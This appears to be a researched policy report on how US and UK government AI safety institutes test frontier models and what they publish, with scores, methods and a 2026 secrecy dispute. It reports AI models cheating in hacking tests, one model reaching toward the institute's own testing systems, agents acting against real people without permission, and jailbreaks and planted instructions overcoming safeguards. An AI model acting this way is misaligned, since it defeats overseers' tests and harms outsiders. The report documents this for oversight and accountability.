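| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
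| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The first report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, included an unflattering finding about Anthropic. American testers got past the new model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get past them too. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. They did not publish the attacks that UK AISI had developed privately. The o1 report has no section on safeguards.

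UK AISI withheld its biology results from both reports, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". CAISI published biology results alongside UK AISI's other findings. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and found that the new Claude model did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. One possible reason for the different decisions is that a score on public questions reveals less than a score on questions written to represent a real threat, but neither institute explained its decision.

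Each report also included scores for rival models as comparisons. The report on Anthropic's Claude included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the report on o1 included Anthropic's models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in the Claude report that these comparisons were meant only to help interpret the results and could not reliably show which model was more capable. The testers had tuned their software to work well with Claude, which might partly explain a rival's lower score.

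Publication also lets outsiders check a government's work. The public summary on o1 says that the model solved 36% of UK AISI's "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges, against 46% for the best comparison model. The technical report gives 46% for both. Readers could notice the discrepancy because both documents were public, whereas only the few recipients of a confidential report could catch a similar mistake in it.

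### More than 40 evaluations and about five reports

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not list the models, the developers or the subjects. By then it had published about five reports, so at most about one evaluation in eight had led to a public report. One of these covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested that April.

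The published share is probably smaller. CAISI gave the figure of 40 while describing what its agreements with developers make possible, and most of its published reports cover Chinese models, which it needed no agreement to test. If the 40 include only tests under agreements, the public has full reports on two of them, those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, or no more than one in 20.

CAISI has published more reports since then. The table lists those known by early December 2026, including items from NIST's list of CAISI publications.

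| Type of evaluation | Models that were the main subject |
|---|---|
| American closed models before release, jointly with UK AISI | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024); o1 (December 2024) |
| Chinese models, by CAISI alone | Three DeepSeek models (September 2025); Kimi K2 Thinking; DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested in April 2026); GLM-5.2 (July 2026); GLM-5.3 (released in August 2026) |
| Chinese model, jointly with UK AISI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |

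No report in the table covers an American model released after 2024, although CAISI has had agreements with American developers throughout.

By any plausible count, there are far fewer public reports than tests, but the comparison has limits. CAISI has not said what counts as one evaluation, so it might count three rounds of tests on one model as three evaluations. A single report can also cover several models. The September 2025 report covered three from DeepSeek and four others for comparison, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation*. A model that its developer never releases may not need a public report, and some findings became public in other ways, as the repairs to ChatGPT Agent did.

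### How UK AISI decides what to publish

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI said it aimed to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. In November 2024 it added that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The policy doesn't specify who selects the results or whether a developer can object.

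UK AISI has named models in some publications and not in others, as the table shows. The table draws partly on UK AISI's index of its posts.

| Date | Publication | Models identified |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First test results | None: the models appear as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow |
| November 2024 | Joint report with CAISI | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus three comparison models |
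| December 2024 | Joint report with CAISI | o1, plus four comparison models |
| November 2025 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | None: results pooled across models |
| Spring 2026 | Two reports on hacking ability | Claude Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | Study of cheating in tests | Three OpenAI and two Anthropic models, but not the model in the most striking case |
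| August 2026 | Report on a testing incident | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 2026 | Simulated attacks on software suppliers | GPT-6 Astra |

#### Colour names

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (UK AISI, 2024) explains that the institute's May 2024 results recorded whether models complied with harmful requests, answered questions correctly and completed tasks. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* reports that all the models were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get around their safeguards. Only two of the models tested could complete short tasks that required several steps.

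When models are identified only by colour names, readers can see that they differ but can't use the results to choose between them. A school or hospital could not find out whether its own chatbot was among those that gave harmful answers unprompted. Every model in the exercise was already available to the public, so the need to protect an unreleased product doesn't explain the use of colour names. The names also led a BBC editor to speculate about which recent models the institute had left out.

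#### Pooled results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined two years of tests to show how AI systems were changing. Pooled results can show what a single report cannot, such as how quickly models are getting better at hacking. Pooling also lets a government use results from confidential tests without linking them to a company.

Reporting only an average hides the differences between models. Raconteur reported in early 2026 that UK AISI had tested 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4 for every 100 attempts. That average could come from 22 similar models, or from 20 strong ones and two that failed about a third of the time. Buyers and the developers of the strong models would want to know which.

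#### Named findings in 2026

By July 2026 UK AISI was publishing results that resembled a ranking. It had examined how often models cheated in hacking tests by breaking the rules or going outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
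- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

If the runs were independent, the gap between the first and last models would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be just over one standard error. UK AISI also called the rates lower bounds, because the AI system it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

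The same publication, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, doesn't identify the model or company involved in one incident, which it calls a "stand-out case". UK AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and it eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

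A few weeks later the institute did name the models in a more serious incident. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test in which it had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block malicious behaviour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. UK AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* on 5 August. The institute may have identified the models within about a week because this time the targets included people outside it, but its stated policy has no rule that it must name models in such cases.

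## Which frontier models has the US government scored in public?

CAISI also publishes scores for named models, but since 2024 every model it has made the main subject of a report has come from a Chinese developer, with American models included for comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

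CAISI had published at least six of these reports by early December 2026. The table covers the first five. OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos Preview.

| Published | Chinese models | Main result | American models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
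| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model so far, but behind the leading American ones | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | About as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview |
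| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (with UK AISI) | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | None in the text |

### The two reports of 2025

For its first report, CAISI ran the DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

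In the second report, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Readers can check that summary against the published scores. Both models scored 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, but K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on the other, a large improvement on V3.1's 36.7%. K2 Thinking also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and GPT-5 on one.

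### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. All scores in the table are percentages except the combined score, which has a 95% confidence interval.

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32 | 71 | 46 | 32 |
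| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44 | 78 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 79 | 63 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 74 | 81 | 79 | 73 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
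| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| Combined score | All five domains | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

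The two accounts differ mainly because they use different tests. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points in the first three rows of the table and by no more than seven in the other six. DeepSeek's technical report did not include the three benchmarks on which its model did worst.

DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited it. Many popular tests may also have become too easy to separate good models, since all four models scored at least 90% on every mathematics benchmark. A third possibility is that models saw some public test questions in training, which would inflate their scores on those tests but not on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The hacking result doesn't fit this explanation well, because CAISI took the challenges from a university's training platform and V4 Pro still did badly. However, CAISI estimated the 32% score from only part of the benchmark.

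### How CAISI combines the tests into one score

CAISI calculates the combined score with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

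p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and approaches zero as ability falls below it.

CAISI cannot directly observe a model's ability or a task's difficulty, so it estimates both by finding the values that best fit its record of which models solved which tasks. Two models with the same weighted total on the same tasks get the same ability estimate, even if they solved different ones. The method is most useful when models have taken different tests, because it gives more credit for solving 60% of a hard set than 60% of an easy one. CAISI's comparison over time used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

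CAISI weights each domain equally, then divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks in the table, this would give half the total weight to the three on which V4 Pro did worst, partly because hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each while mathematics has three. Weighting all nine equally would probably have made V4 Pro look closer to the frontier. Neither method is obviously wrong, but the choice affects the size of the estimated lag. CAISI also gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate.

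#### What a 200-point lead means

CAISI said in its May report that every 200 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by three. In its July reports, it said that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Both describe the same scale with different rounding, because a factor of ten per 400 points is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, per 200 points. One unit of θ therefore equals 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 points.

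Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds of solving a task are about 3.2 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1, and the odds for Opus 4.6 are 3.2 to 1. That gives Opus 4.6 a chance of 3.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 76%. The next table applies the same calculation to easier and harder tasks, and to GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points.

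| V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 50% chance of solving a task to 91%, and a 1% chance to about 9%. "Ten times the odds" therefore means roughly "ten times as likely" only on tasks that the weaker model almost never solves.

The formula also assumes that a model has one general ability. V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves less than half as many hacking challenges, so a single score describes it poorly. A school choosing a mathematics tutor and a ministry worried about cyberattacks should each look at the results for the relevant subject.

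### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared what V4 Pro and an American model cost to run. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text developers use to bill customers, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model's combined score is 51 points below V4 Pro's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points, so it was reasonable for CAISI to treat the two models as similar.

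V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts. It excluded PortBench because its costing method did not work with that benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

A buyer could not have worked this out from the price list, because which model is cheaper depends on how much new input, stored input and output a task uses. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged less than OpenAI for output, at $3.48 against $4.50, and about a fifth as much for input already stored by the service.

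The finding reversed one from September 2025, when CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average.

### Hacking ability in the summer of 2026

CAISI's next three reports focused more on hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

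CAISI ran the three American models with some of their safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers could not do. Anthropic had also limited the release of Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI was therefore willing to publish a dangerous-capability score for a named American model that most people could not use, and it did so in a report about a Chinese model.

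GLM-5.2's safeguard results were mixed. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI tried to hijack it with publicly available attacks, but none worked. CAISI published the rates but kept its biology questions private.

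CAISI and UK AISI reported jointly on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) cautioned that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

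The K3 report also lists GLM-5.2, with an ExploitBench score of 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% six days earlier, and the K3 report doesn't explain the change. Small differences between scores in separate reports may therefore come from the test setup.

The sixth report covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

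### Can outsiders trust the scores?

Outsiders can rerun CAISI's public benchmarks, but not PortBench or CAISI's tests of hijacking and safeguards. In May CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench, which would help people judge the method but not repeat the test.

Other testers have found similar gaps in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI estimated the open-weight lag at four to seven months after testing models that included GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. These estimates make CAISI's results more believable, though neither directly tests its figure of eight months across all five domains.

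CAISI's choice of comparison models also affects how readers see the result. V4 Pro looks weak next to GPT-5.5 but slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI explained how it chose the model for its cost comparison, and says it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. That commitment prevents it from dropping a test that favours China, but doesn't cover which American models it chooses or which findings it puts at the top of the page.

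Some evidence suggests that CAISI tried to run the Chinese models fairly. It used the developers' recommended settings and repeated some of their own tests to check that its setup worked. For GLM-5.2, it adopted a mathematics prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has an interest in the results. Secretary Lutnick responded to the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". On 23 April 2026 the White House said in a memorandum on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) that foreign models distilled without permission "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but lack the full performance of the originals. Eight days later, CAISI reported that V4 Pro looked much better on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's.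 Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum was already out of date, citing the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.1.

The timing does not show that anyone influenced the V4 Pro results. CAISI's advance commitment would have made influencing them harder, and CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival. Politics is easier to see in Lutnick's remarks and in the selection of models than in the scores.

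### Why are the main subjects Chinese?

One explanation is that CAISI doesn't need consent to test open weights. It downloaded the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using either company's service. Other governments can test open-weight models too. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October 2026 that put GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice the previous model's.

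Consent does not explain why CAISI has published no report on an American model after its release. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 through cloud services, but it published their scores in its report on GLM-5.2 rather than in separate reports. Kimi K3 also fits this explanation poorly, because the two governments published their findings four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

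OpenAI's gpt-oss is a better test because it is an American open-weight model. CAISI used it as a comparison in both 2025 reports. On the two hacking benchmarks in the Kimi K2 Thinking report, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%, above DeepSeek's best scores of 36.7% and 40.0%. DeepSeek's models received a full report on their shortcomings and risks, but no known report is mainly about gpt-oss.

National competition explains that choice better, and it is part of CAISI's instructions. According to NIST, CAISI must assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but the instruction to publish covers only Chinese models. Findings on unreleased American models mostly stay private.

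Safety is another reason to report on these models. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so defenders may need a public warning about what attackers can now do. A policy of reporting on the strongest open-weight model, whatever its country of origin, would have selected GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. CAISI has not announced such a policy. If an American company released the strongest open-weight model, this policy would call for a named report, but the Action Plan's instruction on Chinese models would not.

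## What did the US government make secret in 2026?

In 2026 the US government classified a new set of AI tests, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, and refused to disclose the rules for examining models before their release. These decisions concealed test methods, results, rules and participants. The usual arguments for confidentiality mostly concern methods and results, and apply less easily to information about which models officials may examine, for how long, and who else gets early access.

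### What the executive order classified

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), classified the tests but not the rules. President Trump signed it on 2 June, and Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create the tests and the rules.

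The tests, a "classified benchmarking process", measure how good AI models are at hacking. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests do not cover other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

The rules are a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will also receive it early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public release may be later still. The order does not classify the framework itself, but it requires nondisclosure terms for the government's access, which protect the developer's unreleased model.

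The order is ambiguous about who controls the results. It tells officials to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads this as letting the director decide when to share results, which would give the head of an intelligence agency control over who learns them. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) instead takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The wording fits the law firm's reading slightly better, because the order uses the verb "determine" for the coverage threshold and not for the sharing.

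Neither reading gives the NSA control over CAISI's unclassified reports. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order leaves open how much officials will reveal about the factors behind the threshold.

| | What the order provides | What the public had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
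| Results | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No known results from the classified tests; three new CAISI reports on Chinese models |
| Test methods | The benchmarking process is classified | Nothing about the classified tests; partial descriptions of CAISI's own |
| Rules and participants | No instruction to classify them | Neither the framework's text nor the trusted partners' names |

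### The reported halt in June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. The article relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It identified Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction.

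The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. Of the two, only the concern about misuse could justify withholding particular findings.

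Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the *Journal* that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

On 30 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the administration's efforts to secure computer systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also thought CAISI and the NSA could work together.

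The letter shows that a senator from the president's own party objected, but it doesn't independently confirm the halt. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) refers only to "reports" of the halt and cites the *Journal*'s article in a footnote.

### Why reports on Chinese models kept appearing

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 17 days after Budd's letter and about five weeks after the reported halt. It then published reports on Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI published these three reports on Chinese models in two months, after taking seven months to publish the previous three.

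The instruction may have covered only American models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as applying to "leading AI models", which could leave out Chinese models that were some months behind. CAISI also had a standing instruction from the president's AI Action Plan to publish its findings on Chinese models. Alternatively, officials may have ended the pause early or made exceptions. The GLM-5.2 report came out two weeks before the order's deadline for the new tests and framework, so a complete pause cannot have lasted until that deadline.

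CAISI's publications don't show which explanation is right. CAISI had not published a report mainly about an American model since 2024, so a ban on such reports would have made no visible difference. A ban on publishing any scores for American models is unlikely, because the GLM-5.2 report included some.

Some later coverage overstated the halt. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". CAISI had published its GLM-5.3 report only seven weeks earlier, and it released its draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month. NIST lists no model assessment after GLM-5.3, but the 11 weeks from that report to early December were not an unusual gap, since CAISI had gone 20 weeks between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

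The same story raised another concern about CAISI's independence. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which also carried the story, citing unnamed sources. CAISI had no permanent leader at the time. This arrangement could give people outside the testing unit more influence over what it publishes, though it doesn't show that they blocked any particular report.

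### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026, citing an Axios article).

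The next day, administration officials went over the framework with AI companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to sources quoted in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini could not establish whether officials wanted secrecy for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or for some other reason.

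Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives these reported terms:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
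- Developers submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, rather than a single agency.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail. The developer's own employees may have limited access during the review.

These terms would affect what a test result means. Officials learn more about what customers will receive by testing a nearly finished model than an early version, but the developer then has less time to fix problems. Limiting employees' access might reduce the risk of theft or misuse inside the company but could also slow repairs. Outside experts can't assess these trade-offs properly without the text.

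### Objections to secret rules

Critics who disagree about how much to regulate AI have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", Forlini reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian-led body oversee frontier AI, said the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

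Some companies also saw rules that their competitors did not. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Forlini's account of the meeting includes some smaller companies, so it is unclear how widely officials shared the details. A developer that has not seen the rules can't prepare for a review or tell whether its next model is covered. Its customers may also prefer a rival's model if they think the government has approved that model.

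On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help the companies shape regulation in their favour. They also said Congress needed to see it while writing laws on frontier AI. The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but they wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published.

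In August, a group of senators called for a public framework, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. They also asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The government could likewise publish the review framework and put the hacking tests and thresholds in a classified annex.

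Secret rules might matter less if the framework were purely voluntary. The order bars using the framework to create a mandatory licence, but the government has other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would know that the government could force a suspension, but might not know what would satisfy the reviewers.

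The reported exclusion of open-weight models drew opposite objections, that it could spare their developers a review and that it could push customers towards closed models that appear to have official approval. It would also leave out the Chinese open-weight models that Washington is most worried about, although CAISI can still test those after release. American open-weight developers would lose more, because they might not hear about a dangerous flaw before release. The exclusion may not last, because in early August the administration was considering adding open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

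### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

The group asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even a complete victory would probably not reveal any model's score or any test question.

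The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and the Treasury and the export control bureau did not respond in time to the request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argued that the information would lose its value within weeks as developers released new models under rules that outsiders could not check.

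The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages with nearly all the useful content blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the trusted partners' identities and the legal authority.

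On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four defendants. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, based on the same letter, confirms that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September.

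The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

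The index gives the framework's title, date and length, which were previously unknown or known only from officials' remarks. It also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The government cited only the draft order as the programme's legal authority. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms.

The government relied on four exemptions:

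- **Exemption 1** protects information that the government has properly classified for national defence or foreign policy. The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law keeps confidential. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields certain information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with it.
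- **Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government said the partners' names came from developers' confidential customer lists.
- **Exemption 5** protects privileged communications within the government. The letter invokes it for presidential communications, advice given before a decision, and discussions with lawyers.

The reasons for withholding are clearer for some records than for others. Withholding a draft order that contains legal advice is a typical use of Exemption 5. Publishing a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model could reveal a company's customers and show thieves where to look for the model. But those reasons would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing the organisations.

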